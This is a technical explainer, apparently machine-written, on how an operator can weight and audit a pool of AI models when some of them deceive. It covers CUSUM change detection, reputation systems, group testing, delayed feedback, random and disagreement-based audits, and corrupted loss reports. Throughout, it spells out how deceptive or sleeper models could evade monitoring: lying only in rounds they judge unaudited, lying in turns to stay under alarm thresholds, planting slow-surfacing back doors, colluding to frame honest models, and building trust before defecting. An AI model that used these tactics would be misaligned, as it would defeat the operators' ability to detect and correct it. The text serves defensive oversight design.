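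This requires the operator to know which decisions to examine separately. The operator can search widely without needing much more evidence, since trying 1,000 categories of decision raises the target from 11.5 to 18.4, which seven critical errors are enough to reach. But the category has to come up at least seven times. If a model lies on only one decision in the run and otherwise matches the honest models, its record contains one unusual error, and honest models also make unusual errors.

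### Detecting a change in behaviour

A sleeper's good record can hide the evidence of its later lies. In the earlier example with a 1% honest error rate, a sleeper that had made no errors for 5,000 rounds could tell about 50 lies before its weight fell to an honest model's, because the weight depends on the whole record. The likelihood ratio has the same problem if the operator computes it from round 1. By round 5,000, the score that compares 3% with 1% has fallen to −102, and the sleeper would have to tell more than 100 lies to raise it to 11.5.

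The remedy is a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up evidence in the same way but never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this round's evidence)

A model can't build up credit from earlier good behavior under this rule. The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches ln γ, which guarantees that an honest model goes at least γ rounds, on average, before a false alarm. For 100 models and 10,000 rounds, setting γ = 1,000,000 gives a threshold of 13.8 and keeps the expected number of false alarms in the whole run at about one or fewer.

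If the operator tunes the score to detect a model that lies half the time, each error adds ln 50 = 3.9 and each correct answer subtracts 0.68. The sleeper's fourth lie in a row then sets off the alarm. If ten sleepers defect together after those 5,000 rounds and the operator removes them when the alarm goes off, an operator who picks a model at random each round follows about 3.7 of their lies instead of 29. The first lie still succeeds 94% of the time.

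*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes Gary Lorden's 1971 result on how quickly any method can detect such a change. Lorden measured the average delay in the worst case, over all possible times of change and all possible earlier observations. For large γ, no method can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ ÷ KL, and CUSUM achieves this limit. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any γ.

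Lorden's argument helps explain why resetting the score works. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new one-sided test in every round and stopping as soon as any of them succeeds. One of those tests starts just when the behaviour changes, so the delay can't be longer than that test alone would need. Lorden also showed that if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most 1/γ, the average time until any of them raises a false alarm is at least γ.

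With γ at a million, a sleeper that switches from a 1% error rate to 3% goes undetected for about 1,050 rounds. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), CUSUM's worst-case delay is the same no matter when the change occurs. A sleeper can therefore gain weight by waiting longer to switch, but waiting doesn't extend the worst-case time between the switch and its detection.

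Lorden's theory assumes that the new behaviour continues. If a sleeper lies once and then behaves well, the lie adds 3.9 to its score, and six correct answers cancel that increase. If it knows the threshold, it can tell three lies, give 18 correct answers and start again without setting off this alarm. A second score tuned to a 3% error rate would catch that pattern after about 100 rounds. Lorden also analysed a version that tests a range of new error rates at once, which is similar to running many scores side by side.

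A signal that carries more evidence per observation shortens the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to a language model's output to find where the model starts making things up. Its signal carries about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word), against 0.013 per round for the comparison between 3% and 1%. If the operator accepts a false alarm every 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens. An equally informative signal of deception would be far more useful than a list of right and wrong answers.

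### When the reports themselves may be lies

All these tests rely on an operator who sees the true losses. In a large network of AI agents that hire each other for small jobs, each agent may see only how its own dealings turned out, and its reports to the others may be false. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) analyses a general version of this problem.

There are N users, some of them honest, and nobody knows which. In each round, two users meet by chance or circumstance, and each decides whether to interact. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ that the other can't see. If either refuses, both get zero. The benchmark is what the honest users would have earned by always interacting with each other and never with anyone else.

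Christiano's motivating example shows why cheating is hard to prove. Alice can give up 1 to do Bob a favour that is worth slightly more than 1 to him on average but, by chance, is often worth nothing. If Bob reports no benefit, Alice may have been unlucky, Alice may have only pretended to help, or Bob may be lying. Other users can't tell from one report which of these happened.

The protocol keeps a matrix of trust, a table with one entry for every pair of users that gives the probability that the two should interact. Every entry starts at 1. After each round, an online-learning algorithm produces two more tables, "cut" and "join", and updates each pair's trust:

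new trust = old trust − cut × old trust + join × (1 − old trust)

The learning algorithm chooses cuts and joins to increase the payoffs. If the honest users were doing much worse than their benchmark, joining them all to each other and cutting them off from everyone else would have been a clear improvement. But the algorithm guarantees that no fixed pattern of this kind could have done much better than the cuts and joins it chose, so the honest users can't be far below their benchmark. This argument works for every possible group of honest users at once, so the protocol doesn't need to know who they are.

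Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user adds at most order ρk^(2/3) to the honest users' total regret. For k = 10,000, k^(2/3) is about 464. The bound holds even if most users are dishonest and coordinate their lies, though the regret is then divided among fewer honest users.

Christiano also proves that no protocol can avoid a loss of order ρk^(1/2) per dishonest user, which is 100 for the same k, while gathering enough information to identify them. The proof uses coin flips as payoffs, so every protocol earns zero on average. But some group of users will have been lucky in its dealings with each other, and nobody could have known in advance which group that would be. Christiano thinks the upper bound can probably be reduced to the same order as the lower one. The gap arises because the proof of the upper bound needs the trust matrix to change slowly.

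Even this protocol never permanently excludes anyone. To keep the changes slow, it adds a little trust back to every pair in every round. For k = 10,000, two users with the worst possible history still interact at least about 5% of the time.

Several limits stand in the way of practical use:

- Christiano estimates that, with plausible numbers for the favours example, each user would need tens of thousands of interactions before the guarantee meant much.
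- The bound applies to each dishonest user, so an attacker who can create fake users cheaply can still do a lot of damage.
- Interactions have to take place one at a time, with every report available before the next one begins.
- The bound is no better when the evidence is overwhelming. If a user does something that no honest user would ever do, such as a physical assault, one incident should be enough, but the theorem doesn't take advantage of it.
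- The bound depends on the total number of users, even if 90% or 99% of them are honest. Christiano suggests that a better one might depend only on the number of dishonest users.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) studies a problem closer to a pool of models. Many users choose among the same M experts. In each round, one user picks an expert, sees how well every expert would have done, and posts the results publicly. Dishonest users can post anything. If the users are companies and the experts are AI models, the threat is a company that lies about how well the models perform.

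Christiano's algorithm gives each model an overall weight and learns how strongly to recommend it to each company. If a company posts false complaints about a good model, the algorithm learns to stop recommending the model to that company. That company's rounds then no longer change the model's weight, so its complaints no longer affect recommendations to other companies. False praise can raise a bad model's weight, but the algorithm soon learns not to recommend that model to honest companies, because it does badly for them.

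The table compares the resulting regret with two alternatives, assuming 100 companies, 100 models and 10,000 decisions per company. The figures omit constants and smaller terms, so only their relative size is informative.

| | 90 honest companies | 10 honest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Each company learns alone | 215 | 215 |
| Honest companies know each other and share data | 23 | 68 |
| Christiano's algorithm | 53 | 166 |

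Sharing data helps slightly even when nine in ten companies are lying. The algorithm requires the loss of every model in every round, and Christiano leaves open the case where a company learns only how its chosen model did.

### Blame for joint work

Models often work as a team on one result, such as a program that one model plans, another writes and a third tests. If the program fails, the operator observes only one loss for the whole team and has to work out which model caused it.

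Reading the transcript may help, but this has been difficult to automate. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 teams of language-model agents and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best of their three automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Those results predate the current models, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites several newer methods, such as AgenTracer and GraphTracer. A deceptive agent could also write its messages to shift blame onto another agent.

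The operator can instead change the teams from round to round and see which models are on the teams that fail more often. Suppose a team of five fails if any member errs, honest models err on 1% of tasks, and a deceptive one errs on 3%. A team of honest models fails 4.9% of the time, and a team with one deceptive member fails 6.8%. By the rule of thumb, the operator needs about 1,950 team results to identify one suspect among honest colleagues, compared with 525 results when scoring each model separately. With teams of ten, the operator needs about 3,780. If two models always work in the same team, the operator can't tell from the team's results which of them is causing the failures.

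Statisticians know this problem as group testing. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) traces it to Robert Dorfman, who pointed out in 1943 that the army could screen soldiers for syphilis with far fewer tests by mixing their blood samples. A mixed sample that tests negative clears everyone in it. When tests are noiseless, *GROTESQUE* (2013) gives a lower bound of order D log(N/D) on the number needed to find D bad members among N.

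Group testing saves many tests when bad members are very rare, but 10% is not very rare. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten models out of 100, so identifying the right ten would take at least 44 yes-or-no tests even if the results were always correct, compared with 100 if each model were tested separately. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a constant share of members is bad and results are sometimes wrong, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to n ln n for n members. For 100 models, n ln n is about 460, which must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise.

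A deceptive model also needn't spoil every task. *Group Testing with Probabilistic Tests* (2010) proves that on the order of K log(N)/p³ tests are enough to find up to K bad members among N when each affects a result only with probability p. For a model that sabotages one task in ten, the factor 1/p³ is 1,000. The result is an upper bound, and better methods may need fewer tests, but it suggests that a model can be much harder to identify if it sabotages only some tasks.

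These methods assume that a model's effect doesn't depend on who else is in the team. A group of colluding models could break that assumption by sabotaging a task only when a particular honest model is present, so that the honest model appears to cause the failures. The operator could look for this by testing pairs of models as well as single ones. Testing all 4,950 pairs among 100 models raises the target score only from 11.5 to 15.4. But with random teams of five, a model works with any particular other model in only about 4% of its rounds, so evidence about a pair would build up about 25 times more slowly than evidence about a single model.

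## When feedback comes late

Updating the weights and testing for deception both assume the operator learns how a round went before the next one begins. Many harms a deceptive model could do take much longer to surface. A back door in a software update does nothing until somebody uses it, and a skewed research result may look sound until another team tries to build on it. Ordinary outcomes can be slow too. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that companies testing a change to a product may wait 30, 60 or 90 days for results such as customer retention.

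With a delay of d, the feedback on round t arrives at the end of round t + d, after the system has made d more decisions. Immediate feedback means d = 0. The delay is measured in decisions, not days, so a company that reviews 50 updates a day and discovers faults after ten days has a delay of 500.

### A copy for each pending decision

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, analysed the simple remedy of running d + 1 separate copies of the algorithm in rotation. With d = 2, copy A handles round 1, B handles round 2 and C handles round 3. The feedback on round 1 arrives at the end of round 3, just before A's next turn in round 4. Each copy has its own weights and always receives the feedback on its earlier rounds before it acts again.

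Each copy therefore faces an ordinary problem without delay, but a shorter one, of T/(d + 1) rounds. The usual bound for Hedge over n rounds is √(n ln N / 2). Adding up the copies gives

(d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1) × ln N / 2) = √((d + 1) T ln N / 2)

The regret grows from order √(T ln N) to order √((d + 1) T ln N), because each copy must learn separately which models are good. The same step works for the honest-share bound, with ln(1/h) in place of ln N. In the running example, a delay of 500 raises the ceiling on the excess over the average honest model from 23 to 514. With a delay above about 1,900, the ceiling exceeds 1,000, the largest excess that fixed equal weights could produce.

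Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend the method to varying delays. Each round goes to any copy that isn't waiting for feedback, and the system starts a new copy if all of them are waiting. They also explain why no method can improve on the rotation in the worst case when the delay is fixed. Suppose each model's loss stays the same for d + 1 rounds and then changes. The feedback on the first of those rounds arrives at the end of the last one, so the system has to make every choice in the block without any feedback from it. With d = 500, the 10,000 rounds amount to about 20 decisions, each with losses 501 times as large.

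That worst case requires errors to come in long runs, including those of the honest models. If losses are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Joulani and colleagues show that delay only adds a term to the regret rather than multiplying it. Honest models' mistakes may often roughly fit this pattern, but the operator can't assume that deceptive models' errors will, because those models choose when to lie.

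### What a defection does before the first correction

Suppose ten deceptive models hold 10% of the weight, feedback arrives 500 rounds late, and all ten start lying in the same round. The system makes 501 decisions before any feedback on a lie can affect the weights. If it picks models at random in proportion to their weight, it follows a lie with probability 0.1 each time. The expected loss over those decisions is about 50, compared with 0.1 for the single decision it would make before an update if feedback were immediate.

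The theory gives nearly the same figure. If honest models never err and the operator discards any model at its first recorded error, the ceiling without delay is ln(1/h), or 0.105. With 501 copies in rotation, the ceiling is 501 × 0.105, or about 53. Deceptive models reach 52.5 by taking turns, each lying until the operator discards it.

The table gives these figures for other delays. The last three columns are ceilings on the excess over the average honest model when copies are used in rotation.

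| Delay | Lies followed before the first correction | Ceiling if honest models never err | Ceiling if they average at most 500 errors | Ceiling for any number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 10.4 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 35 | 76 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 114 | 231 |
| 500 | 50.1 | 52.8 | 283 | 514 |

Delay can also raise the risk of following at least one lie. When feedback was immediate and honest models never erred, that risk was 10% over the whole run. If the operator draws a new model in each of 501 blind rounds, following at least one lie is practically certain. The operator can bring the risk back to 10% by drawing one model and keeping it until feedback shows an error. The expected number of lies is still 50, but it now comes from a 10% chance of 501 lies and a 90% chance of none. Keeping one model is much better if a single lie can cause a disaster, but much worse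 if the harm grows faster than the number of lies. A model may also detect that the operator keeps following it.

Sleepers gain the most from a delay. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, ten sleepers made no errors for 5,000 rounds and then won every weighted vote for about 28 rounds after they started lying. A delay of 500 rounds extends that to about 528. A random pick would follow about 460 lies before the first correction. A sharper test wouldn't help during the delay, because no feedback on the lies has arrived yet.

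### When delays vary

Rotation wastes information because each copy learns only from its own rounds. In the running example, each of the 501 copies handles only about 20 rounds. The alternative is to keep one set of weights and apply each loss when it arrives.

To see what this costs, compare the system with an imaginary twin that receives every loss at once and so obeys the undelayed bound. The two differ only by the losses that are still missing. Applying one round's losses can change the expected loss of a decision by at most η/4, so with σ rounds missing the gap is at most ησ/4. A round with a delay of 30 is missing for 30 decisions, so over the whole run the missing rounds add up to the total delay D. Hedge's excess over the average honest model is therefore at most

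ln(1/h)/η + ηT/8 + ηD/4

and with the best η this is √((T + 2D) ln(1/h) / 2).

*Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015) proves a bound of this order for two other standard algorithms, almost unmodified, even when an adversary sets the delays without restriction. It counts immediate feedback as a delay of one, so its √D corresponds to √(T + D) here. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) turns the comparison with a twin into a general method. The method splits the regret into a learning term, computed as if there were no delays, and a drift term caused by the delays.

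For a fixed delay of 500, the single set of weights has a ceiling of about 717, worse than the 514 from rotation. It is more useful when delays are uneven. Suppose ten decisions early in the run each take 5,000 rounds to settle and the rest settle at once. The total delay is 50,000 and the ceiling is 76. The recipe also lets the system skip rounds with extreme delays, accepting a loss of at most 1 on each. Skipping those ten lowers the ceiling to about 33. But skipping them assumes that a slow harm is no worse than any other, and an operator who fears hidden back doors would be discarding the evidence that matters most.

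*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, by Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), has the strongest general result so far. Their algorithm achieves the optimal order √(T + D) when the delays are unknown in advance and the environment can choose them in response to everything that has happened. They also show that with uneven delays, no way of assigning rounds to separate copies always achieves this order. The shortfall is a factor that grows very slowly with the number of pending rounds.

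### Watching only some of the pending decisions

All these methods assume that the operator eventually sees the feedback on every round, which may require monitoring hundreds of past decisions at once. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) studies the case where the operator can track at most C pending rounds and permanently loses the feedback on the others.

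If the delay is fixed and feedback on a tracked round covers every model, a constant tracking capacity C is enough for regret to grow at the same rate as with unlimited tracking. The system divides the run into batches, follows one model throughout each batch, and tracks one randomly chosen round from it. With a delay of 500 and room for 11 tracked rounds, batches of 50 rounds are enough, so the operator tracks only 200 of the 10,000 decisions.

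For uneven delays, a C that grows roughly like log T is enough. In one version, the operator decides at the start of each round how long to track it, usually briefly but occasionally for a very long time. A flaw that takes 500 rounds to surface will usually be missed, so the algorithm assigns a correspondingly larger loss when it does detect one. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) extends the approach to decisions on a continuous scale. Its example is a clinical trial that can monitor only a limited number of patients, so side effects in the others go unrecorded.

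These results describe growth rates. With the constants the 2025 paper gives for fixed delays, the bound for the running example is above 10,000, the largest possible loss. The analysis also assumes that all losses and delays are fixed before the run starts, but a deceptive model that could tell which rounds the operator was tracking would lie in the others.

### Delays that a deceptive model can lengthen

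A deceptive model may be able to choose harms that take a long time to surface. This would violate the assumption in Joulani and colleagues' theorem that delays are independent of the system's decisions. The bound of Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues would still hold, but it depends on the total delay, which the deceptive models could increase.

Deceptive models gain a further advantage if their lies surface later than honest mistakes do. Hedge leaves a model's weight unchanged when a loss is missing, just as it does when the loss is zero. Suppose honest models err on 5% of decisions and the operator sees those errors at once, while ten models lie constantly and each lie takes 500 rounds to surface. At η = 0.1, the liars' share of the weight rises from 10% to about 57% before the first lie surfaces. At η = 0.0092, it rises to only about 12%. The operator can remove this advantage by waiting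 a fixed period after each round and then applying all of that round's losses together, but the weights then respond more slowly to honest models' errors too.

van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays*, analyse delays that differ between experts. The main term of their bound depends only on the losses and delays of the experts in the benchmark. With the honest models as the benchmark, slow feedback on the deceptive ones doesn't increase that term. But the delays have to be fixed in advance, and the 50 units of expected loss from a joint defection remain, because no algorithm can react to losses it hasn't seen.

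Some feedback arrives only after the deployment has ended. The theory usually cuts delays off at the last round, since later feedback can't affect any decision. *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (2021) treats such feedback as withheld by the adversary. In the running example with a delay of 500, deceptive models can lie throughout the last 501 rounds, and those lies won't reduce their influence on any decision. If every harm takes longer than the whole run to surface, the weights never change during the run. The operator can still carry the late results over to the next deployment, which limits a model or supplier that wants to be used again.

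Letting the run continue indefinitely does not help much either. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) proves that, under statistical assumptions, a learner can eventually converge even if delays are unbounded, but this guarantee does not limit the harm done by any particular date.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

An operator can use an early signal, such as the grade a code scanner gives an update, while waiting for the real outcome. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, show when this helps a learner that sees only the outcome of the option it chose. If each signal value has a stable relationship to the later loss, the effect of the delay depends on the number of possible values or on the delay, whichever is smaller. With 100 options, ten possible grades and a delay of 500, the signal cuts regret by more than half, ignoring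 logarithmic factors. If an adversary controls the relationship, the signal doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

A deceptive model is a good reason to expect the second case. That analysis assumes the loss depends on the signal and not on which option produced it. But a clean scanner grade on an honest model's code doesn't predict the same loss as a clean grade on code written to pass the scanner. Training a predictor on past outcomes doesn't solve this. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* lists a stable relationship between signal and outcome among the requirements for such a predictor, and a sleeper's defection would break that relationship.

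It is safer to use the signal only to choose which outcomes to investigate, and to change the weights only after an outcome is confirmed. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) presents a method of this kind for a limited budget of checks. The method checks more often when the signal leaves more uncertainty about the outcome, but it sets a minimum chance of a check before the signal arrives. While the budget lasts, a model therefore can't reduce that chance to zero by producing reassuring signals. The method assumes that a check gives its result immediately, so it suits an expensive code review better than a harm that takes months to appear.

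The operator can also delay a consequential action until the feedback arrives, as long as the feedback doesn't depend on taking the action. For example, another team can repeat an experiment before anyone relies on the result, but waiting won't reveal a back door that only works once the software is in use. After discovering one such back door, the company can still re-examine every update that the same model approved and remove any planted flaws that haven't been used yet.

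The delay is measured in decisions, so the operator can also shorten it by deciding more slowly. If at most 50 decisions can be unsettled at once and the ten models defect together, the system follows about 5 lies before the first correction, instead of 50. But it then makes only about a tenth as many decisions in the same time.

Applying the limit only to critical decisions holds up less work, but is still restrictive. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions are critical and spread evenly over the run, about five are unsettled at any time, and a joint defection corrupts 0.5 of them in expectation. Allowing only one unsettled critical decision at a time reduces this to 0.1, but the operator could then make only about 20 of the 100 before the run ended.

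## When feedback is rare or wrong

Waiting for feedback doesn't help if nobody ever checks the answer. A thorough review of one software update might take an expert a day, so an operator may be able to audit only 500 of 10,000 decisions. It then has to choose which decisions to audit and what to assume about the other 9,500.

### Auditing at random

Helmbold and Panizza proposed this problem under the name label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for it. The method needs only a small change to Hedge:

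1. All the models answer, and the operator acts on their answers as usual.
2. The operator then decides at random whether to audit the round, with probability ε (epsilon).
3. If it audits, it finds out every model's loss x and multiplies that model's weight by e^(−ηx/ε).
4. If it doesn't audit, it leaves the weights alone.

Dividing by ε makes up for the rounds that nobody checked. If the true loss is x, the estimated loss is x/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, so its average is ε × x/ε = x. With ε = 0.05, a lie that an audit catches counts as 20 lies.

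The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves that with m audits on average, the expected excess over the best model is at most T√(2 ln N / m). For 100 models, 10,000 rounds and 500 audits, that is 1,357. The proof uses a looser inequality than Hoeffding's lemma, which doubles the bound. With the lemma, the bound is T√(ln N / (2m)), or 679. If the operator audits every round, this equals the usual √(T ln N / 2).

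For the honest-share bound, ln(1/h) replaces ln N as before, and the excess over the average honest model is at most 103. The method amounts to running ordinary Hedge on the 500 audited rounds, so the expected excess on those rounds is at most √(500 × 0.105 / 2) = 5.1. Those rounds are a random twentieth of the run, so the excess over the whole run is at most 20 times that.

| Audits in 10,000 rounds | Excess over the average honest model | Excess over the single best of 100 | Lies followed if honest models never err |
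|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 | 152 | 0.105 |
| 2,000 | 51 | 339 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 103 | 679 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 230 | 1,517 | 10.5 |

Auditing only a twentieth of the rounds raises the ceiling by a factor of about 4.5, not 20. No method can do much better in the worst case. With two models and 500 audits, the textbook's lower bound on the excess over the better model is 0.14 × T/√m, or 63.

These ceilings apply to the average over many runs, and a single run can exceed them. The textbook also gives a bound that holds with 95% probability, but for 100 models and 500 audits it is about 9,960, which is nearly the largest loss possible.

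Audits also take effort. If one audit counts as much as one error, the upper bound on their total is lowest, at about 330, with about 110 audits. The best number of audits then grows like T^(2/3), and so does the total. *Prediction Learning and Games* proves that this growth rate is unavoidable when audits and errors count equally.

### If honest models never err

The last column of the table comes from the rule that discards a model at its first observed error. When the operator sees every outcome, this rule limits the expected number of lies followed to ln(1/h), or 0.105. With random audits, a lie removes the liars' weight only with probability ε, so the limit rises to ln(1/h)/ε. Auditing 5% of rounds gives a limit of 0.105/0.05 = 2.1.

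Ten models that all lie until the first audit get close to this. They last 20 rounds on average, and the system follows 2.0 of their lies. If they take turns lying, it follows 2.1.

The chance of following at least one lie rises much more. It was 10% when the operator saw every outcome. When audits cover only 5% of rounds and the operator makes a new random pick of model each round, it is 69% if the deceptive models lie together and 85% if they take turns. Keeping one model until an audit shows an error brings the chance back to 10%, as it did when feedback was late, and a weighted vote is still never wrong.

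### Audits that nobody can foresee

All of these results fail if a model can tell which rounds the operator will audit. The averaging step assumes that auditing a round doesn't change a model's loss in it. A model that behaves well in audited rounds and lies in the others has an estimated loss of zero. If all ten deceptive models can do this, an operator who picks models at random follows about 950 lies over 10,000 rounds, and the audits find none of them.

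Deceptive models that recognise only some audits are also dangerous. Suppose they recognise nine audits out of ten and lie whenever they see no sign of one. The operator then catches a model after about 191 lies on average instead of 20, and follows about 20 lies instead of about 2.

A fixed schedule, such as auditing every twentieth decision, is therefore a poor choice. The proof still holds if the models know which earlier rounds the operator audited. So the operator can keep audits unpredictable by waiting until every model has answered before randomly deciding whether to audit, and by auditing those answers instead of setting special test questions.

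A strict budget can also reveal when no more audits will occur. If the operator has used all 500 audits by round 9,000 and the models know it, they can lie in the last 1,000 rounds without risking an audit. The textbook's remedy is to audit slightly less often than the budget allows. If the operator audits each round with a probability of 4.3% instead of 5%, the chance of exceeding 500 audits is at most about 1%.

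### Auditing where the models disagree

Random audits spend most of the budget on rounds in which nearly all the models agree. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, make the audit probability depend on the disagreement instead. On a yes-or-no question, if models with a share x of the weight say yes, the operator audits with probability

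4x(1 − x) + η/3

or always, if that exceeds one. It still divides each loss by the probability of the audit. At low learning rates, the operator audits an even split every time, a 90–10 split 36% of the time and a 99–1 split 4% of the time.

Castro and colleagues prove that this method has the same regret bound as auditing every round. Suppose the honest models in the running example err independently on 5% of decisions, and any constant liars have already lost their weight. The operator then audits about 19% of rounds, or 1,900 in total, and the ceiling stays at 23. If the operator spread the same number of audits evenly, the ceiling would be 53.

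The number of audits the method saves depends on the pool. If one expert is better than every other by a margin Δ in every round, the method needs roughly √T/Δ² audits over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For T = 10,000, that is 400 audits at a margin of 0.5 but 10,000 at a margin of 0.1, where the theorem does not guarantee any saving. A pool with 90 similar honest models has no clear leader, so the saving depends only on how often those models agree.

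The method can miss errors that every model makes. When all the models agree, it allows an audit probability of zero. This doesn't hurt regret, because the models all have the same loss, so an audit wouldn't show which is better or change their shares. But if an update contains a back door that all 90 honest models overlook, the ten deceptive models only have to agree with them, and the operator may never audit the update.

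Sleepers with a lot of influence also reduce the chance of an audit. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, ten sleepers held 94% of the weight after 5,000 rounds. If they then lie together, the operator audits the first lie only about a quarter of the time. If they held 99% of the weight, the chance would be 7%.

The operator can set a minimum audit probability, since the theorem holds for any probability above the required one. With a minimum of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of 100 unanimous errors is 63%. Catching one can't show which models are deceptive, but it shows that agreement among the models doesn't guarantee a right answer.

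### Scoring only the answer that was followed

So far, each audit has scored every model. Often, though, the operator learns only how the answer it followed turned out, for example when each model writes a different program and the operator runs just one. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played.

The operator can again divide the followed model's loss by a probability, this time the chance of picking that model, and count a loss of zero for the rest. But a model that the system follows 1% of the time gets a score only 1% of the time. With these estimates, the total-weight proof gives a bound of √(2TN ln(1/h)) on the expected excess over the average honest model, which is 459 in the running example instead of 23.

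The size of the pool now matters. With 1,000 models, 100 of them deceptive, the ceiling on extra errors is 1,452, which exceeds the 1,000 that fixed equal weights could cause. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves that regret against the best of N models over T rounds must grow like √(TN) under bandit feedback.

The operator detects a lie only if the system follows it. If honest models never err, each deceptive model can therefore get the system to follow one lie before the operator discards it. Ten deceptive models can do up to ten units of harm this way, compared with 0.105 units when the operator scores every model.

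There are two ways to reduce this cost:

- **Shared answers.** If several models give the same answer, one outcome scores them all. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2026), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, settled the best possible regret for k possible answers, which is of order √(Tk log(N/k)). With three answers, such as installing an update on none, half or all of the computers, this is about 324 before constants. The corresponding figure for 100 separate answers, √(TN), is 1,000.
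- **A second score.** Saad and Blanchard (2023), in *Constant regret for sequence prediction with limited advice*, show that combining two experts and seeing both their losses improves the guarantee substantially. Their result requires answers that can be averaged and a suitably curved loss, such as squared distance.

The textbook also describes a difference between penalties and rewards that matters for sleepers. A favoured model that starts to fail loses influence quickly if the operator penalises errors, but merely stops gaining influence if the operator only rewards successes.

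### Seeing only one kind of error

A company finds out whether an update is faulty if it installs it, but may never find out if it rejects it. Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. In the textbook's illustration, a seller can cut open the apples classed as rotten but has to sell the others unchecked. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines the general problem, in which the learner sees the right answer only after predicting "1". *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses the order of the cases.

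Suppose honest models never err, and a deceptive model recommends installing a faulty update. If the system follows an honest model, it rejects the update and gets no feedback, so the deceptive model keeps its weight. If it follows the deceptive model, it installs the update, discovers the fault and discards every model that recommended it. Ten deceptive models therefore get only one faulty update installed if they all lie at once, but ten if they take turns and enough faulty updates come along (about 955 on average).

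Blocking good updates is much less effective. As soon as the system follows an honest model, the company installs the update, sees that it works and learns which models objected. A system that picks a model at random would wrongly reject only about 0.1 good updates before that happens. But with a weighted vote, if sleepers with most of the weight start rejecting every good update, the company installs nothing and never gets the feedback that would correct the weights.

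The company can remedy this by testing some rejected updates on an isolated computer. If it tests a random 5% of them, ten deceptive models taking turns can get about 1.7 faulty updates installed, down from ten.

### When the reported losses are false

Wrong feedback is harder to deal with than feedback that is rare but accurate, because the operator has no direct way to tell which reports to believe.

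The simplest case is feedback that is wrong in only a few rounds. In each of those rounds, the system's true loss can exceed its reported loss by up to 1, and the honest models' reported loss can exceed their true loss by up to 1. Ten such rounds therefore raise the ceiling in the running example from 23 to at most 43.

The errors can do more damage if they affect different models at different times. *Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, 2025) analyses this case. After each round, the operator sees a reported loss for every model. The differences between each model's reported and true losses add up to at most C, the corruption budget, over the run. The paper assumes that at least one model has no true loss. The aim is to keep the system's total true loss low.

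If the operator knows C, it can follow a randomly chosen surviving model each round and discard any model whose reported losses total more than C. The perfect model always survives, because its reported losses are all false and can't add up to more than C. Any other survivor has a true loss of at most 2C. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the system's expected true loss is at most (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, and that no method can guarantee less than about ½C(log₂ N − 1). With 100 models and C = 10, these bounds are 117 and 28.

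The loss can be many times C because the budget applies to each model separately. In the proof of the lower bound, a random half of the models err for C rounds while the reports show no errors. The reports don't distinguish the two halves, so the system errs half the time. Then the bad half starts to err openly, and the adversary repeats this with a random half of the remaining models. This can happen about log₂ N times without any model exceeding its budget.

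That worst case has only one good model in the pool. With 90 perfect models out of 100 and C = 10, each deceptive model can tell 21 lies before the operator discards it. Ten of them don't show up in the reports, and the eleventh that does takes the model over the limit. An operator who picks models at random follows about 2.2 of these lies in total.

Hedge can do much worse than the discarding rule if its learning rate is high. At η = 1, Hedge's true loss can grow almost like C². The adversary first uses up the budget on false reports against the perfect model, whose weight falls to e^(−C). Other models, each with more weight than the perfect one, then take turns doing harm that the reports hide. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, show that a rate of 1/C brings the loss back to order C log N. The running example's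 rate of 0.0092 would suit a C of about 109, so its low learning rate already gives some protection against false reports.

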